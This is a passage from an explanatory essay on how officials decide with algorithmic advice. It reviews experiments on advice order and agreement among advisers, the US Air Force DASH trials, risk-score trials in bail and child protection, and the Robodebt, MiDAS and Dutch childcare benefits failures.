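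In 1,000 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the first person in about 210 and wrongly in about 130. Compared with people who received advice, tiebreakers got about 78 more of the 210 right but about 43 fewer of the 130. If all errors count equally, that is a clear improvement of about 35 cases. A benefits office might disagree if most of the 43 additional errors were demands for money that claimants did not owe.

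The method also needs more staff. The first person had to work through every case without help, and between 22 and 49 per cent of cases went to a second person because of disagreements. But an office using the method could show that a person had judged each case independently, which a signature under a recommendation does not show.

### Several opinions, or one opinion in parts

If a single recommendation focuses people on one answer, several might encourage them to compare answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. They answered first, read the advice and then gave a final answer.

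With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task, and when the five split three to two, reading their advice did not improve people's answers.

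With three advisers, what mattered most was whether they all agreed:

| Task | Adopted the majority's right answer: all agree / split | Kept their own right answer against a wrong majority: all agree / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

On incomes, people who had the right answer switched to a unanimous panel's wrong one nearly four times out of five. One dissenting adviser made people much more willing to keep a right answer, but also less willing to correct a wrong one. Following a unanimous panel is reasonable if unanimity makes an answer more likely to be right. But these advisers were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had investigated separately.

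In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model judged each price from the car's photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so participants had no good reason to trust it more when they did.

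When the parts agreed, showing them raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the share who overrode wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the parts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect, so people treated agreement as confirmation but did not treat disagreement as a warning.

Accuracy was highest, at 66.9 per cent, among participants who saw both the parts and explanations, compared with 61.8 per cent among those who saw only the combined verdict. People who always followed the AI would have scored 75 per cent. Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain to people agreeing with the AI more often and found no sign that they had become better at spotting its errors. The same problem could easily arise in a benefits office. A clerk who sees an overpayment in both the tax record and the employer's record may treat them as independent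 evidence, although both figures could come from one mistaken payroll entry.

### Where a summary appears

The order of information matters even when its content stays the same. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in one order or the other. On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and about 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

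Participants did not fully notice how much the AI summary influenced them. It had more influence than the reviews in about 28 per cent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6 per cent. Warning people to distrust AI might therefore not help, since many participants already said they trusted the reviews more.

Participants made shopping decisions for an imaginary friend, and some of the summaries flatly contradicted the reviews. Still, moving a summary takes almost no effort. A welfare office could put the claimant's own letter above the summary of the case file, and a ministry could do the same with a tool that summarises public opinion. Getting a busy official to read the letter is harder, because someone who starts with the summary can stop there.

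### The US Air Force's DASH trials

Military staffs often need a plan more than a yes-or-no answer, so software for them may propose several courses of action. The Air Force began testing such software in Las Vegas in April 2025, in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Breaking Defense reported the main result of the first trial in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

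The second trial, in summer 2025, concerned choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and an Air Force team watched battle managers work without software, then built tools to help them. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Its accuracy was "on par" with theirs.

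Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the trials, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said the machine produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The official difference in the number of options is much larger, perhaps because one figure counts options per problem and the other counts options per hour. Claude added that not all the machine's options would work. For example, it sometimes proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

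The task in the third trial, in September 2025, was to produce whole courses of action, such as plans to protect a disabled ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

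The gap is large, but comparing the best of several tools with people's overall result favours the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the people often forgot or misremembered. The company that made the best tool had reformatted all of it so the software could use it. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

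The Air Force measured its own results. The team that led the trials is also developing the battle management system the tools are meant for. In the second trial, the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, collected the data on operators' performance and workload. The wing also took part in the third trial and analysed workload in a later one, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The wing has relevant expertise, but an outside evaluator would have less reason to want the project to succeed.

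The headline figures mostly measure how quickly the software produced options and how many were valid. They are weak evidence about deliberation, because an officer could receive better options and still choose badly. To test how well officers choose, the Air Force would have to slip flawed plans into the software's list and count how many officers chose them, as Skitka's group did with wrong prompts.

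### What a list leaves out

In the second DASH trial, two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, and an officer reading all of one tool's solutions within the hour would have 0.6 seconds per solution, so the list has to be shortened. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. An officer who has time for only the top three is relying on how the software modeled that intent, and the top option can have much the same effect as a single recommendation.

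A long list can also cover a narrow range of choices. All 300 solutions were choices of weapon for destroying the target, and none was to wait, watch or leave it alone. Someone may consider those possibilities at another stage. But an officer who sees hundreds of ways to attack could easily feel that all the options are still available, when the most important decision, whether to attack at all, was made before the list was produced.

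A tool can reasonably leave some options out. Miller accepts that it may narrow the choices to a manageable number, and a staff officer also discards most ideas before briefing a commander. But the commander can ask the officer what else they considered, and software should make that just as easy. It could show which options it rejected and under what rule, always include the option of not acting, and let users add their own options and see the evidence on them. Even then, it can assess only the kinds of option its designers anticipated. The skin-cancer tool offers seven diagnoses, so a doctor who suspects another gets no evidence about it.

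An organisation can test for missing options by asking experienced people to work on the same problems without the software, having independent judges pick out their best ideas, and counting how many of those ideas are missing from the machine's list. The Air Force could have made this comparison in the DASH trials, where people already produced options without software. The share of valid options does not show whether better ones are missing. A tool that offered ten sound ways to bomb a radar station would score 100 per cent, even if the best plan was to jam the radar instead.

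## Field trials in courts and child protection

Green wanted agencies to test officials and software together before relying on the combination. Researchers have run several such tests in American courts and child-protection agencies, with professionals deciding real cases. In the strongest tests, risk scores were provided for randomly selected cases, so a clear difference between cases with and without a score is very likely due to the score.

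### One bail judge in Wisconsin

Shortly after someone is arrested in the United States, a judge decides whether they can go home until the case is over. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge can accept a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond) or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, scores each person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. The scores depend on age and eight facts about the person's criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

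Imai, Jiang and colleagues tested the PSA there in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2022). Clerks numbered cases as they came in, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The analyses so far cover 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial.

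The judge's mistakes are hard to count because, when the judge demands bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around this problem. They count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then causes trouble, and demanding bail from someone who would not have caused any. Only the first kind can be observed directly. But because cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or needless bail, so if more of them get signature bonds when the judge has the score, fewer must be getting needless bail.

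The trial's counts for new crimes show how this works:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

With the score, the first kind of error fell by 1.1 percentage points. Needless bail fell by 0.7 points, because the share of harmless people who got signature bonds rose by that amount. Total errors therefore fell by a little under two points. The same calculation for missed court dates shows an increase of almost one point. Differences this small can easily arise by chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, found no clear change in accuracy on any outcome.

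The score changed few of the judge's decisions, so it could not have improved them much. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. When the judge had the printout and departed from the recommendation, the decision was usually more lenient.

The score never decided a case by itself, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. It could do better or worse than the judge only where the two disagreed. When the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended bail, the outcome is on record. In the reverse situation, nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. Even at the favourable end of that range, following the score would have led to more errors than the judge made on missed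 court dates and violent crime. The main error was recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, but that comparison is from 2024 and is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

These error rates treat needless bail and a new crime as equally bad, so a county that cared far more about preventing crime would rate the harsher score more favourably. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considered bad enough.

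The trial also observed only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?*, their study of child protection. Another judge might have used the printout better or worse. Because the same judge decided both groups of cases, anything the judge learned from the printouts could have improved the decisions made without them, which would hide a benefit. The researchers used only first arrests partly to reduce this problem.

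### What other judges do with a score

A larger trial took place in four counties in Utah, where judges make the first decision on bail from an online file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The Utah judges were much harsher than the score, whereas the judge in Dane County had been more lenient than it. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the score, judges demanded cash bail although the score would have recommended release. With the score, that share fell to 46.1 per cent, and the share of people released without bail rose from 18.3 to 23.6 per cent.

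A shift that large in a trial of this size is very unlikely to be chance, so some judges do respond to the PSA. The raw figures can't show whether they decided better, for the same reason as in Wisconsin: nobody knows what the people held on bail would have done without bail.

*Triage Score* also identifies a limit of any risk score. The score estimates what will happen if the judge does not demand bail, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change the outcome. Some people will commit a new crime either way, while others will do so only if released without bail. Bail could even make a crime more likely, for instance if someone who cannot pay it loses a job while in jail. The right decision can therefore differ for two people with the same high score. Imai and colleagues propose scores that account for what would happen both with and without bail, though they have not yet built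 one.

The trials fit the wider evidence. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), concludes that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. One analysis it cites, by Viljoen and colleagues, pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

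The review also covers research on overrides. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges who departed from sentencing recommendations tended to give black defendants longer sentences. Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges. The less accurate judges often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address hardly predicts misconduct. If the quality of overrides varies this much between judges, a trial with one judge cannot show what happens when a whole state adopts a score.

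Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the frequent overrides as a reason to worry less about automation bias in courts. That is fair, though some of those overrides may reject good advice.

### Child-protection teams in Colorado

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year and cannot visit every family. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports of abuse or neglect. They sent an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases.

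The tested tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant a chance of 48 per cent. It relied mainly on the family's past dealings with child protection. It did not use the child's race or the new allegation, and it did not recommend what action to take.

The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. It randomized by household whether the teams could see the scores. The teams did not have to look at the scores, but their notes show that they looked in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

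Grimon and Mills measured the effect with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own judgments. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.166 injury-related admissions. Giving teams access to the scores reduced this average by 0.034, or 21 per cent. A year earlier, Grimon and Mills (2025) had estimated a reduction of 29 per cent.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. If the scores had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.068). Within the usual margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a 43 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit gives slightly firmer evidence of a benefit (p = 0.046), but the researchers chose only the six components before the trial, not how to combine them. They found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or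 how often the agency removed them, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

The teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate, though they did not simply follow the scores. They investigated about as many families as before, and children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. The children the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, although that result was only marginally significant.

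The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When teams had the scores, they more often mentioned siblings, custody, and changes in the family's situation, each by about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a long family history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty, which supports this explanation. But the researchers cannot rule out that any prompt to think about the family's history would have helped as much as the score.

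The evidence on inequality is weaker. Without the scores, black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps appeared to shrink by 50 to 80 per cent when teams had the scores, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers have since traced to a statistical command that did not work as they had assumed.

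The trial did find a significant change in who got investigated. Among children with below-median scores, black children had been 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated, and that gap largely disappeared when teams could see the scores. But only 170 children in the trial were black, and one group in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

Nobody tested using the score alone to decide whom to investigate, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if only the 30 per cent of children scored as highest risk had been investigated. They used the actual outcome where this rule matched the teams' decision. They assumed, in favour of the score, that children investigated only by the teams would have been no worse off without a visit. For children who would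 have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit helps.

Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did better than this estimate for the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the evidence on children's safety when it says the combination would outperform automation. Estimating who would be investigated requires fewer assumptions. Under the score alone, significantly more Hispanic and low-income families would have been investigated than under teams working without it.

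### Evidence from three other counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score beside the usual case records made decisions much closer to the score. They placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

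This is good evidence that a score can redirect an agency's attention while people keep the final decision. The fall in later reports is harder to interpret. The children may have been safer, but reports may also have fallen because children in foster care no longer lived in the home that prompted the first report. Foster care also separates children from their families, so whether more of it is a benefit depends on how many of those children needed to leave.

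Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar tool since 2016. Staff who screen reports of neglect see a score from 1 to 20, but for the highest-risk families the system instead shows a notice recommending an investigation. A supervisor can override this default but must explicitly approve the decision not to investigate, which takes more work than following the recommendation.

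In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared how decisions about black and white children changed after the tool was introduced. Before then, reports involving black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both reductions were concentrated among high-risk families, where the default applied.

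This was not a randomised trial, so something else that changed in 2016 and affected black and white families differently could account for part of the result. For removals, the researchers made a second comparison, with allegations the law always requires the county to investigate, and got a similar result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclosed in a 2023 draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, that they had also built the tool under contract to the county.

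For a time, a fault in the Allegheny software showed staff some incorrect scores, creating something close to an experiment with planted errors. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, which found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Screeners could read the allegation and the family's records, so they had some means of noticing that a score did not fit. This is encouraging, since participants in laboratory experiments often followed wrong advice. But the fault affected only a small share of reports, and the displayed score was usually close to the correct one.

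Screening teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon because of a technical limitation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk families and assigned more of them to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk families, and faded after the first few months. Stevenson and Doleac likewise found that Virginia's recommendations lost influence over time.

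### Why the results might differ

| Place | Who decided | What they could see | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | One judge | Scores and a recommendation | Few decisions, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Utah | Judges working from files | Scores and a recommendation | More people released without bail |
| Colorado county | Teams of about five | A score | Which families got a visit, and probably fewer injuries |
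| Northampton County | Supervisors | A score with case records | More foster care and services for the highest-risk children |
| Allegheny County | Screeners and supervisors | A score, or a default for the highest risks | Smaller racial gaps |
| Western county | Teams of up to four | A score, in the morning only | Slightly fewer investigations of low-risk families, at first |

Grimon and Mills emphasize the information that only people had. The Colorado score left out the new allegation, so the workers knew what they could add. This fits the pooled experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, where combinations did best when people were already better at the task than the AI. But the Dane County judge also had information that the score lacked, including the officer's account of the arrest, and still gained nothing measurable from the score.

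How much the score adds to a person's knowledge may matter more. The PSA summarizes nine facts, most of which an experienced judge can take in at a glance. The Colorado model saves far more work because it draws on several hundred facts, scattered through years of family records that a team has only minutes to read.

Team discussion may also help. Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, so colleagues could object if a worker misread a score. Racial and other gaps narrowed more in larger teams on some measures, but the researchers had not assigned team sizes at random, and larger teams did not clearly protect children better. Teams also made the decisions in the western county, where the effects were small and short-lived, so discussion is not enough by itself.

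The Colorado and Utah trials also differed in when people could see the score. A Colorado team heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, so its members could form a view first. If the team then sent an investigator, that person started without knowing the score and could find that nothing was wrong. In Utah, the PSA was one document in a file, so a judge could read it before the officer's account. The judge's bail decision then took effect without a follow-up visit by a second person.

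Child-protection teams and bail judges also use predictions differently. A child-protection team can make only a limited number of visits, so it needs to rank families, and a score can help with that even if it is often wrong about individual cases. A bail judge has no fixed number of people to release and, like a parole board, must still decide in each case how much risk is acceptable.

Some of the contrast between the two trials may not be real. The Wisconsin researchers mainly asked whether the judge's decisions matched what people would have done, while the Colorado researchers asked whether children ended up in hospital. The Colorado result is also close enough to chance that a repeat of the trial might find a much smaller effect. An agency already using a tool could withhold the score from a small random share of cases each year to check whether it still helps after the first few months,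 when its influence in the Colorado county had begun to fade.

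## Inquiries, audits and interviews in government offices

Few agencies test a system on randomly chosen cases, so most of what outsiders know about automation in government comes from inquiries into failures, audits, official registers, and interviews with staff. Inquiries can show how a failure came about, because investigators can obtain emails and legal advice and question the officials involved. They can't show how often automation fails, because they are held only into systems that have failed.

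### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a national scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that was close to the fully automated version of the housing benefit office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, explains the method. The system averaged a person's pay for a whole tax year over its 26 fortnights, then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that the original report was right. It demanded money from anyone who failed to do so.

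Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims benefits and truthfully reports that she has no earnings. The system averages her pay for the tax year over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore shows A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she reported zero, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000.

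The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule that cuts her payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by (1,000 − 150) × 0.5, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing. The average is also A$1,000 a fortnight too low for July to December, but that error doesn't help her because she claimed no benefits in those months.

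Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later Royal Commission, notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it suits students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works full-time over the summer and claims benefits in term is in much the same position as the woman in the example.

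In version four of the housing benefit office, the office sends a debt notice unless a clerk objects. Robodebt left it to the claimant to object. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips about five years old.

According to Royal Commission text reposted by Self-Employed Australia, Australian officials had averaged people's incomes before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the figure matched their real income. Compliance officers had also been involved. The new scheme applied averaging automatically whenever a person did not supply other information that the agency accepted. Its projected savings depended on moving the process online and reducing the involvement of agency staff, preferably to none.

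ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* reports that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in July 2023 that averaging annual income did not follow the method of calculating income that the Social Security Act required. It also found that the results were frequently inaccurate and that the demands caused suffering. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but an annual average could not show which ones.

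Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." A clerk would have cleared the woman in the example within minutes by phoning the employer. But Sun's summary leaves out the people who designed and defended the scheme. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

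Outside scrutiny also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

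Individual appeals did not stop the Robodebt scheme. An appeal can expose a faulty rule only if someone with power over the rule reads the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback on new programs.

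### The law Australia has yet to pass

The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automated decisions, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. Publishing the rules might have ended Robodebt early, because even people who can't program could see that dividing a student's annual pay by 26 doesn't show what the student earned in each fortnight. Tests on invented cases with known answers, which Danielle Citron recommended, would have exposed the error before launch.

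The government agreed to consider both the framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that closed in January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework.

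On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create a mandatory framework. The bill would implement both of the commission's recommendations on automation, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own version, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website.

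Agencies have some guidance in the meantime. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, requires express legal authority for any system that itself makes an administrative decision. This addresses the legal gap in Robodebt, but Parliament can also authorise a bad use of automation. In June 2026, UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, warned about a bill that would let the national disability insurance scheme automatically decide a person's support needs and access to funding. Robodebt got a calculation wrong, but even a correct formula could not settle how much support a disabled person needs, because that decision depends heavily on judgment.

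### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had committed fraud. The system automated a judgment about people's intent as well as a calculation about their pay, because fraud requires an overpayment that results from an intentional falsehood or omission. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, one contractor recommended automation to change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

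MiDAS compared claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not give a weekly breakdown, the system spread the total evenly over 13 weeks, the same error Robodebt made over a longer period. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks on benefits.

The system then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they might no longer use. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and had them choose from a list of reasons why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If they ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim for them, MiDAS found intentional fraud even if they had denied lying. It also found fraud if they did not reply within 10 or 14 days. The penalty was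 two to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could collect it from tax refunds and wages.

People could take part at almost every stage, but their involvement often amounted to very little. An employee might click to record that no questionnaire had come back, and the system would issue its finding overnight. Staff could also make the finding themselves, using the same decision trees as the machine. An examiner reviewed Patti Jo Cahoo's file and opened a fraud investigation in May 2014. A year later, because the questionnaire had gone unanswered, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo said she had not known about the questionnaire, although records show that someone had checked her account 22 times in the meantime.

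Accounts of MiDAS usually say that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time. This figure comes from the agency's first review, in which it re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Those were cases that the computer had decided by itself. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover far more cases:

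| Cases in the agency's reviews | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final count, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final count, all cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

The last percentage is calculated from the two rows above it. If the final count of computer decisions includes those in the first review, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest, so the first batch was not typical. None of these figures includes the 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

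A reversal also did not necessarily mean that the person had received the right amount. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had therefore often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labelled it as fraud, and it had no means of assessing intent. In a review, the US Department of Labor objected that the system made findings of wilful deception without any employee assessing the person's credibility and intent.

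The error rate was 44 per cent in cases referred to investigators, against 85 per cent in the others, but the investigators may not have caused the difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, and the ones it referred may have been different from the start. The investigators also did not stop the averaging error. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) on 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter.

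Averaging was the agency's practice until the federal government disallowed it, so an employee who accepted the figure was following policy and not necessarily showing automation bias. More attentive staff would have changed little unless they also had permission to reject the average.

The agency itself gave different figures for how many cases it had automated. In its final count, it attributed 64 per cent of the reviewed findings to the computer. In a settlement of an earlier lawsuit, it had estimated that about 14.8 per cent of its findings potentially resulted from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". The gap probably reflects different definitions, but it shows that a legal test means little if one click by an employee is enough to turn an automated decision into a human one.

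In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). By then, some of those accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials kept a larger role. From 2013 the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to look for errors and fraud in applications for childcare benefits. The model selected files for officials to review, but it did not determine whether anyone had committed fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model was partly self-learning, and parents it selected had their benefits suspended while officials investigated them.

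The official saw that the model had rated an application as high-risk but not why. A clerk who receives "recover 180" is in a better position, because the clerk can at least compare the figure with a payslip. With an unexplained high score, the official has no specific claim to check and disprove. If the file looks normal, the official may conclude that the family is innocent, or that the fraud is well hidden and needs a longer search.

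The suspicion had partly come from officials. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office about €2.7 million. It found that inspectors should not have kept records of people's second nationality or used them to decide whom to investigate, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). Pinsent Masons reports that nationality data also went into the risk model. The tax office also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a family's risk score, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A high score could therefore reflect one official's suspicion but look like independent evidence to another official.

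The consequences were severe because the tax authority could reclaim a full year of a family's childcare benefit over a small mistake, whether a model or a lottery had selected the family. A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. The government resigned in January 2021. A better model would have selected fewer innocent families for investigation, but families with small mistakes in their paperwork also needed a fairer repayment rule.

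After the scandal, the data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Systems in ordinary use

These three cases became famous because they went wrong. Learning about the systems that never make the news requires a survey. In March 2024 the New South Wales Ombudsman published the first attempt to map automated decision-making across the Australian state's agencies and local councils. *Automated decision-making systems* (Fischl, 2024) summarises the findings. Use was widespread and growing, and most of the projects were still in development. Agencies had sought little expert advice, particularly on whether their projects were legal.

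That last finding matters more than the number of systems. Australia's welfare department received a legal warning in 2014 and went ahead anyway, but an agency that never asks a lawyer has no such warning to consider. Most of the projects were unfinished, so the agencies could still easily have asked.

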